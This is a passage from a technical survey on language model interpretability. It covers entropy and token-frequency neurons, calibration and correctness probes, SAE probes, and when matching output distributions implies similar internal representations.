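Measuring the original model's loss directly on the same texts gives a tighter bound than the SAE certificate does, 5.5 bits instead of 7.9 for layer 30 with 10,000 texts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and intend the certificate as a test of the SAE. Its three terms are more informative for that test than the pass mark, because they distinguish a poor reconstruction from a pool that lacks the necessary features.

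The certificate concerns average loss and doesn't depend on whether anyone can interpret the features. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the activation strengths but reassigned them to randomly chosen features, the loss gap grew sharply in all three models. So the SAE's particular directions matter, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that a dictionary of uninterpretable directions could behave the same way.

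One of the paper's examples shows that features can be readable even when the reconstruction doesn't preserve the model's output distribution. The prompt states that no protein in a tray is insoluble and that catalase is one of the proteins, and the original model continues with "insol", the start of "insoluble". At layer 24, one of the three strongest features has the top tokens "sol", "dissolve" and "soluble", which fit the argument well. But when the reconstruction replaces the activation, the model predicts "a" instead.

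## What makes the distribution confident or spread out?

A feature can make a model more or less confident without promoting any token, because the final normalisation divides the residual stream vector by a number that grows with the vector's length. If a feature lengthens the vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, every logit shrinks towards zero and the distribution flattens.

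### How a longer vector flattens the distribution

As before, token t's logit is zₜ = (uₜ · h) / s, where h is the final vector, uₜ the token's rescaled unembedding row and s the divisor in RMSNorm. Suppose a component adds a vector n for which uₜ · n = 0 for every token. If the divisor becomes s′, the new logit is

zₜ′ = uₜ · (h + n) / s′ = (s / s′) zₜ

This is the same as dividing all the logits by a temperature of s′/s. If n is at right angles to h, that temperature is

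s′ / s = √(1 + ‖n‖² / ‖h‖²)

To halve the logits, n has to be √3 (about 1.7) times as long as h. Halving the logits has the same effect as a temperature of 2. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, it raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02 nats and keeps the ranking the same.

A component can also sharpen the distribution, because h may already contain something in the ignored direction that the component can cancel. Suppose the part of h that the unembedding reads has a length of 3, and the ignored part has a length of 4. They are at right angles, so the whole vector has a length of 5. The table changes only the ignored part:

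| Length of the ignored part | Length of the whole vector | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.33, 1.67, 0 | 0.817, 0.154, 0.029 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 5 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 9.54 | 10 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |

(LayerNorm adds its learned offset after the division, so the offset's share of each logit doesn't shrink and the ranking can change slightly.)

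Real unembeddings shrink vectors in some directions almost to zero, and these directions form a near-null space. A singular value decomposition finds them by splitting a matrix into perpendicular directions and giving each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Small's singular values drop to almost zero for roughly the last dozen of its 768 directions.

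### Entropy neurons

Researchers had already noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had large output vectors but hardly affected any particular logit. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* named them entropy neurons, because increasing their activation changed the output's entropy more than increasing other neurons' activation did. It was unclear how they did this, but the size of their output vectors suggested that they had a function, since training penalises large weights and should otherwise have shrunk them.

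Stolfo and colleagues gave the first full account. They looked for neurons with large output vectors whose cosine similarity to the unembedding rows varied little from token to token. The six they selected in GPT-2 Small wrote almost exclusively into the unembedding matrix's near-null space.

To test whether these neurons worked through the normalisation, they set each neuron to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the divisor recalculated and once with the divisor held at its original value:

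share through the normalisation = 1 − (change with the divisor fixed) / (change with the divisor recalculated)

For 100 random neurons, the two changes were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the divisor was fixed. (The share is only a rough guide, because the two routes can push the loss in opposite directions.)

The team found entropy neurons in all seven models they tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters. About 80% of these neurons' effect went through the normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some activations during training, may explain some of the difference. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced near-null space than an otherwise identical version trained without it.

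One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model's top token is correct and lowers it when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron limited the loss. The three-token example shows the same trade-off, since halving the logits raises the loss by 0.27 nats when A comes next and lowers it by 0.73 nats when C does.

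The same neuron is active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. In the second half, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it, and the model becomes very confident. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-half average, the entropy in the second half fell by up to a further 70%. When they forced three induction heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell almost to its earlier level, so the heads that make the model confident also activate a neuron that limits its confidence.

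### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that change confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. If qₜ is token t's share of the training text, these neurons act along

vₜ = log qₜ − average of log q over the vocabulary

Adding α times v to the logits multiplies the odds between two tokens by the ratio of their frequencies raised to the power α. If one token is 100 times as common as another, α = 0.5 multiplies its odds against the rarer token by ten. Token-frequency neurons can therefore change the ranking of tokens, which entropy neurons mostly preserve.

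The main experiments used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. When this model is uncertain, its predictions tend to be closer to the token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues ablated neurons while holding the logits' component along v constant. For five selected neurons, holding it constant removed much of the ablation's effect on the loss. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

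One of these neurons moves the output towards the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This has that effect because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. A researcher who saw only the neuron's logit weights could easily conclude that it moves predictions away from the token frequencies.

### Confirmation and revision

If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working in a model whose divisor is constant. Baroni and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-2 Medium that they had fine-tuned to use a constant divisor. The same three entropy neurons were strongest in both models. Ablating any of them raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the new model.

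The new model was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons explain only part of the overconfidence. The new model's loss on web text was 0.025 nats higher than a model fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalisation intact, so GPT-2 Medium can predict web text almost as well without the mechanism.

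In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) found entropy neurons in four more models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller output vectors than the others, so a search for neurons with large output vectors would have missed them.

They also found that entropy neurons can affect which answer a model gives. Their prompts make a false statement and then start to repeat it, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5, another small Microsoft model, answered "English", but switched to "Japanese" when they set 12 entropy neurons to their average activations. Only 0.4% of answers that reflected the model's own knowledge changed to the false one, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons. Of the answers that matched neither the model's knowledge nor the false statement, 2.5% changed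 to the false one, compared with 0.3% for random sets. Changing only the temperature can't change which token is most likely, so the switches probably came from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits.

Entropy neurons may not explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concluded that they can't explain the change, because it found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights. But it didn't compare how active the neurons were. It also considered only the quarter of neurons with the largest output vectors, which could exclude the relevant ones in a model like Llama-3-8B.

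The most important revision is that the near-null space matters for more than confidence. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in ten models. Xu replaced the final vector's component in these directions with its average and compared the result with random changes of the same length, holding the divisor fixed. Replacing the component moved the logits less than the random changes did, but the KL divergence and the change in loss were several times as large on average.

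The effect on the distribution depends on whether the logit changes fall on likely tokens, as it does with the compressed unembeddings of Kadav and colleagues. Xu found that the bottom directions carry several times their 5% share of the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most likely tokens.

The effect was uneven across texts. These directions changed the prediction more than random ones in only 47–68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the excess loss. Xu's results are compatible with the account of entropy neurons, since they show a second, direct route from the near-null space to the output when the divisor is fixed. But Xu used a wider band (5%) than Stolfo and colleagues did (about 1%), so it is still unclear how much entropy neurons themselves contribute to the choice between likely tokens.

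Earlier layers also affect confidence. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) measured how sharply the path of activations bends from one token to the next. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, sharper bends correlated with higher entropy. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the bend accounts for only about 2% of the variance in entropy. But small changes to an activation along the path changed the bend and the entropy together, while changes in unrelated directions did not. According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi and colleagues found that late layers partly correct a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions.

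### Features that are active on many tokens

SAEs also find features for this mechanism. Most of them are dense, which Sun and colleagues define as active on more than a tenth of tokens. Researchers had suspected that dense features were artifacts of training, since each SAE feature is supposed to be active only rarely.

To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary features, dense features appeared as before. These results held for both dictionary sizes they tried, so the density comes from the activations, not the training.

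Dense features tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that this happens because a feature's strength can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs one feature for each direction. The paper proves that, for a single quantity and a weak sparsity penalty, the best SAE uses one feature if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time and two opposite features otherwise. SAEs that allow negative strengths don't form these pairs.

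Sun and colleagues then measured how much of each feature's encoder vector lay in the ten directions that the unembedding stretches least. For 99.6% of features, the share was below a fifth. Three quarters of the remaining 0.4% were dense, and these dense features made up 40% of all the dense features at that layer.

Removing the activation's component along some of these features changed the output's entropy much more than doing the same for 50 random features. As with entropy neurons, the change was much smaller when the researchers held the normalisation's divisor fixed. The combined activity of one opposite pair also correlated strongly with the entropy. Other features in the near-null space had almost no effect on entropy and may be related to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of all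 dense features, and most of their analysis covers one model.

### Why common methods miss these features

A list of the tokens that a near-null feature promotes doesn't show what the feature does. In Gemma, the near-null features had their highest logit weights mostly on tokens that the model had rarely seen in training, and the texts that activated the features were also hard to interpret. A researcher browsing features would probably dismiss these features as noise.

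Methods that hold the normalisation's divisor constant, such as direct logit attribution and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, remove this effect. In the derivation above, a fixed divisor means s′ = s, so n has no effect on any logit. A feature that acts only through the divisor would have practically no connection to the output in such an attribution graph, even if it halved every logit. To find it, researchers have to ablate it, let the model recalculate the divisor, and measure the entropy or the KL divergence. Repeating the ablation with the divisor fixed shows how much of the effect depends on the normalisation.

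The same problem affects estimates of the damage done by an SAE's reconstruction error. If the divisor is held fixed, an error in a direction that the unembedding ignores doesn't change the output probabilities. But if an SAE failed to reconstruct the ignored part of length 4 in the earlier example, the vector's length would fall from 5 to 3, and recomputing the divisor would lower the entropy from 0.83 to 0.56 nats. The KL divergence would be about 0.08 nats, even though the SAE had reconstructed everything that the unembedding uses.

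## Do features show whether the model's probabilities deserve trust?

Entropy neurons and related features can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Whether its probabilities deserve trust depends on the relationship between the probability of the next token, the model's uncertainty about the answer, and whether the answer is correct.

### Tokens, answers and facts

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model might give the first token "Canberra" a probability of 0.4, "The" (for "The capital is Canberra") 0.3 and "It" 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats, almost the maximum for three tokens, even though every likely continuation names Canberra. Another model might start with "The" 99% of the time, so that its first-token entropy is close to zero, and then, three tokens later, split its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "Sydney".

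Token entropy therefore mixes doubt about wording with doubt about fact. Semantic entropy separates them. Researchers sample several complete answers, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Semantic entropy is zero for the first model and log 2, or 0.69 nats, for the second. Many studies avoid the problem by using multiple-choice questions. The model answers with a single letter, so researchers can apply the softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D alone.

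Neither method measures correctness. A model that answers "Sydney" every time has a semantic entropy of zero and is always wrong.

Calibration is the agreement between probabilities and correctness. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use the common measure, expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, the probability of the model's top answer, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

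calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

If a bin contains 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 70 of them are right, its gap is 0.2.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence helps to find mistakes. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy has zero calibration error. A model that is right 62% of the time could give every answer a confidence of 0.62, but those scores wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Halving every confidence score would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking of the answers unchanged. AUROC measures this ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

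### Features for familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave some of the first evidence that features track what a model can recall. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Of the features that were active on one group and not the other, those that separated the groups best were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

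These SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also affected the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, raising the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. Raising the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common, and in one example the model invented facts about a player who didn't exist. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the usual caution about strong steering applies.

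Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced later heads' attention to the name, including in the heads that normally retrieve facts about it. But when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, its output favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names.

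Another feature, in the older Gemma 2B chat model, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 when researchers measured it just before the answer began and excluded refusals. It is most active on texts about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. The result doesn't show whether the feature adds any information about correctness beyond the output probabilities, which the model computes anyway.

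In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar people and topics inhibit them, so Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger this inhibition, and Haiku responds with an apology. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Here too the interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

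One of Haiku's mistakes shows the limits of this mechanism. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the name was familiar, and inhibiting them strongly enough led to a refusal. Haiku usually answers correctly when a name is familiar, but it can recognise a name without being able to recall the requested fact.

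### Separating uncertainty from error

A feature that is more active on wrong answers may only reflect uncertainty, since models are wrong more often when they are uncertain. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from incorrectness in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They ran each model on half of the 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set and computed the entropy over the four answer letters. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and dropped the rest. They then divided each quarter into right and wrong answers, which gave four groups.

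For each SAE feature, they made two comparisons. They compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct answers to isolate uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident correct answers to isolate error. They did not use the fourth group, uncertain wrong answers. A feature passed a comparison if it was significantly more active in the first group than in the second, at the 5% level. They called features that passed both comparisons "confounded".

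| Kind of feature | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Kept its label when the cut-off moved to the median (Llama, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | 38.7%, 61.1% |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 | 7.5%, 16.4% |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 | 90.2%, 63.1% |

Patel and colleagues then set features to zero at the last token, keeping the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy and entropy again. Removing the incorrectness features had almost no effect. In Llama they tested 137 of them one at a time, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03 percentage points. Some uncertainty features were essential. Suppressing a single one in Llama's last layer cut accuracy by 10.21 points, and the largest drop in Gemma was 8.70 points.

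For the confounded features, they first tested candidates individually and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. That left 55 features in Llama and 39 in Gemma. They suppressed all of these together on the other half of the questions, and compared the result with random features that had passed the same screening:

| | Llama accuracy | Llama entropy | Gemma accuracy | Gemma entropy |
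|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random features suppressed | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Confounded features suppressed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The same Llama features also raised accuracy on two other tests, by 0.81 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.70 points on RACE. Gemma's gain on MMLU amounts to about 14 more correct answers out of 7,000, which could be due to chance.

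The much larger change is in entropy, and in Llama it almost certainly made the probabilities less trustworthy. The paper gives no calibration error, but its figures put limits on the model's confidence. For any distribution with an entropy of H nats, the top probability is at least

1 − H / (2 log 2)

Suppression raised Llama's accuracy slightly, from 62% to 63%, but made the model more overconfident. Before suppression, the average entropy was 0.824, which allows an average confidence of at most 76%, so Llama was overconfident by at most 14 points on average. After suppression, the average entropy fell to 0.205, which implies an average confidence of at least 85%, so Llama was overconfident by at least 22 points.

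One of the paper's own checks supports the same conclusion. Patel and colleagues screened Llama's 102 confounded features only for lower entropy, and 86 passed. Suppressing those 86 reduced entropy by about as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.78 points.

The labels are also less reliable than they sound. When the cut-off is set at the median, so that no questions are left out, Llama has 4.6 times as many confounded features, mostly because features from the other two groups now pass both comparisons. Features labelled "incorrectness only" had therefore often narrowly failed the test for uncertainty. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the features in the table probably qualified by chance. They argue that the lack of effect is still informative because they measured it on the features that were easiest to tell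 apart from the confounded ones. That seems reasonable for multiple-choice answers, but the features could matter when a model reasons at length.

Features can also predict errors without any intervention. A classifier that used just three confounded features from layer 18 of Llama's 32 predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. If Llama answered only when the classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of the questions and get 81% of those right. Using the classifier to decide when to answer also worked better than giving Llama a fifth option, "I don't know". With that option, Llama answered 91% of questions with 63.7% accuracy, whereas a lenient threshold on the classifier gave 66.0% accuracy on 90% of them.

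However, the entropy of Llama's four answer probabilities predicted correctness slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, and needed no SAE or training. Abstaining on high-entropy questions would probably work about as well. The three features have the advantage of being available just over halfway through the network.

### When activations beat the output

Other researchers have looked for signs of correctness in the whole activation. They use a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weight for every entry of the activation:

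P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w and b come from training on labelled examples. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained such probes on 11 models with between 124 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave the model a question together with a right or wrong answer and probed the activation at the last token. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models they also tried measures based on the output:

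| Model | Probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The output measures are close to chance because models learn popular misconceptions in training and repeat them with high probability. On three more ordinary sets of questions, the advantage of using activations disappeared. Asking Qwen2-7B whether the answer was correct gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, and a classifier based on its activations gave 0.91 to 0.97.

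The probe learns its weights from human labels and may pick up something specific to the dataset, so its success doesn't prove that a model "knows" better when it repeats a misconception. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that these models have some more general signal. The answers came from the datasets rather than the models, so the results don't show how well a probe would catch a model's own mistakes.

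Eusebi and colleagues did test models' own choices, using multiple-choice questions and nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. Their probe combines the top option's probability with measures of how the feed-forward outputs add up from layer to layer, such as whether a layer pushes against the final direction. They scored it by the error rate among the answers a model keeps, averaged over all possible cut-offs for abstaining. On questions about document summaries, this average fell from 30.3% to 10.1% for Llama-3.3-70B. On a reading-comprehension test, where the output probability was already a good guide, it fell only from 1.8% to 1.4%. As in the misconception study, activations helped most when the output probabilities were a poor guide.

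A probe can also correct the probabilities. Miao, Cho and Ungar trained one to predict the difference between each option's ideal probability, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and the probability the model gave it. They then added the predicted difference to the model's probability. On MMLU, this cut the calibration error of Mistral-7B from 18.5% to 3.3% and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%.

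Individual SAE features did much worse in both papers. Cho and colleagues examined 24,576 features from layer 6 of GPT-2, and each explained less than 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. Layer 6 put the features at a disadvantage, since GPT-2 probes worked best at the last layer. When Miao and colleagues ablated 300 features one at a time, the calibration error changed by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Steering with the 128 most promising features together made accuracy and calibration slightly worse.

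These results suggest that information about correctness is spread over many features. They don't show that SAEs lose this information, because a probe that learns thousands of weights from labelled data has an advantage over any single feature.

### SAE features against plain probes

A fairer comparison is between a probe trained on the SAE's feature strengths and one trained on the original activation, using the same labels. The features can't contain more information than the activation, because the encoder computes them from it. But if a concept corresponds to a few features, a probe that uses only those might need fewer examples and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

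In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task they used a validation set to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then repeated the selection with SAE probes included and checked whether the score on new examples rose. With plenty of data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, which makes a validation set unreliable, they compared SAE probes directly with a plain probe and again found no benefit.

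They also generalised worse. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences because it wasn't active on the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues think weak baselines may explain it. When their SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks. That fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use every token. They caution that probing is only one use of SAEs, and that even a perfect dictionary might offer only a small advantage in probing.

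Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tested them on others. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features fit it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap with the linear probes.

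A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new jailbreaks than one trained on the original activation. The probe on the reconstruction wasn't restricted to a few features, so the SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of other negative results, such as the low steering scores that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *AxBench*. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

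*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later study by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), supports the idea that SAEs can miss many of the features they are supposed to find. They tested four types of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three types recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may differ from a model's activations in ways that matter, but if real SAEs have similar gaps, an SAE could reconstruct activations fairly well and still lack a feature for likely errors.

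Features do have one advantage when someone needs to know why a classifier works. In a task of telling AI-written text from human text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUROC of 0.82 that responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. A classifier for wrong answers could depend on a similar accident and fail on new questions, and a readable feature can reveal this before anyone relies on the classifier. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could have found the same flaw without an SAE by running their ordinary probe on a large collection of text and looking at the tokens where it scored highest.

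## How far do output probabilities and internal representations determine each other?

Activations sometimes predict a model's mistakes better than its output probabilities do, so they can contain information that the next-token distribution lacks. Two models can give exactly the same probabilities for every text and still have different internal activations.

The argument that Elhage and colleagues made about word embeddings gives a way to construct such a pair. Write x for the final vector after normalisation and W for the unembedding, so that the logits are Wx. Choose any invertible matrix M, multiply x by it, and undo the change in the unembedding:

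(W M⁻¹)(M x) = W x

Every logit and probability stays the same. In the example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, x could be (2, 1), with unembedding rows (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0, 0) for C. If M adds the second coordinate to the first, x becomes (3, 1) and the rows become (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are still 2, 1 and 0, but the angle between the rows for A and B has changed from 90 to 135 degrees.

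Some interpretability tools are unaffected by this. If M also multiplies a feature's decoder direction, the feature's logit weights stay the same, and a linear probe can undo the change in its own weights. But an SAE's training loss depends on lengths. If M doubles all lengths along one direction, an error in that direction costs the SAE four times as much, so training may find different features. (Even on identical activations, SAEs with different random seeds find partly different features.)

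### When equal outputs fix the final vector

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that a linear change like M is the only freedom left, under certain conditions. Suppose two models of width d give the same probabilities for every text. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for any tokens a and b

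(wₐ − w_b) · x = log(pₐ / p_b) = (wₐ′ − w_b′) · x′

where w is a token's unembedding row and the primes mark the second model. Take d pairs of tokens and stack the differences between rows into square matrices D and D′. Then Dx = D′x′, and if D is invertible,

x = D⁻¹D′ x′

The matrix D⁻¹D′ is the same for every text, so a single linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's.

The proof requires both D and D′ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This means there must be at least d + 1 tokens whose row differences span the whole space. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so this is usually a mild assumption. The two models must also have the same vocabulary and width, and their probabilities must match exactly.

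The same equations work within a single model. Under the diversity condition, anyone who knows the unembedding can solve for the normalised final vector x from one complete output distribution, so x contains no information that the distribution lacks. In practice, this is difficult because tiny errors in the probabilities become large errors in x along the near-null directions.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped the requirements of diversity and equal width. They proved that two models have the same output distribution exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their vectors that affect the probabilities. For example, suppose the vectors have three coordinates, but the tokens' rows differ only in the first two. The third coordinate then adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so another model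 could replace that coordinate with any function of the text, or leave it out, and give the same probabilities.

This shows which linear properties models with the same output distribution must share. Suppose a linear probe on a text's final vector can predict whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?". If the probe uses only the parts of the vector that affect the probabilities, a similar probe works on every such model. A probe that reads the third coordinate might not work on the other models.

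Some facts about directions are equivalent to facts about probabilities. For example, if we ignore components that don't affect the output, the difference between the unembedding rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between the rows for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the log-odds between the first two words are the same multiple of the log-odds between the second two in every context.

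These theorems cover only the last vector. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) say that extending them to earlier layers is an open problem.

### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never have exactly equal distributions, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models whose distributions are close. Even when the KL divergence between two models' distributions is small, their final vectors can be completely different.

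Their proof constructs two such models. In two dimensions, one can picture the tokens' unembedding rows as arrows of length ρ around a circle, with each text's vector pointing closest to the row of its most likely next token. The second model has the same tokens in a different order around the circle. As ρ grows, both models give the same top token a probability approaching 1 for each text, and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. But the texts' vectors do not change, and for a suitable reordering no linear map turns one model's text vectors into the other's. When Nielsen and colleagues raised ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for equivalent vectors, never rose above 0.001.

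This can happen because KL divergence gives very little weight to unlikely tokens, even though their logits still help determine the geometry. If we add a fourth token, D, to the three-token example, with a logit of −10 in one model and −20 in another, D's logits differ by 10 but the KL divergence is only about 0.00004 nats.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained pairs of image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors. Two of the models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the cluster of truck images lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. This shows that equally good models can have different representations. However, the models' output distributions also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment doesn't show that representations can differ when the distributions are nearly identical.

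They then defined a stricter distance, based on how much the differences between two models' log-probabilities vary across texts and tokens, with unlikely tokens counting as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2dε, where d is the model's width and a dissimilarity of 1 is close to the maximum. For a model of width 4,096, this bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0001, so it has little practical use for language models. In small synthetic tests, wider networks did learn closer distributions and more similar representations.

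Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure, the root mean squared distance between the two models' logits after subtracting each distribution's average logit. A small logit distance guarantees similar final vectors. KL divergence limits the logit distance only if every probability stays above some minimum. Even with a minimum of one in a million, the squared logit distance can be about 760 million times the KL divergence.

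They tested the consequences by training "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified bird images. A linear probe on the teacher's final vectors identified an attribute of the bird, such as the colour of its crest, with 92% accuracy. Accuracy was 72–75% for students trained to match the teacher's logits, but 6% for those trained on KL divergence, barely above the 3% expected by chance. The students trained on KL divergence still recognised the species as well as the teacher did.

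But the logit-trained students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of measure. The comparison didn't include language models either. If the result holds for them, it is another reason for caution about SAEs trained on KL divergence. Matching all logits has a drawback too, because the logits of very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise.

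### Reading a model's width from its outputs

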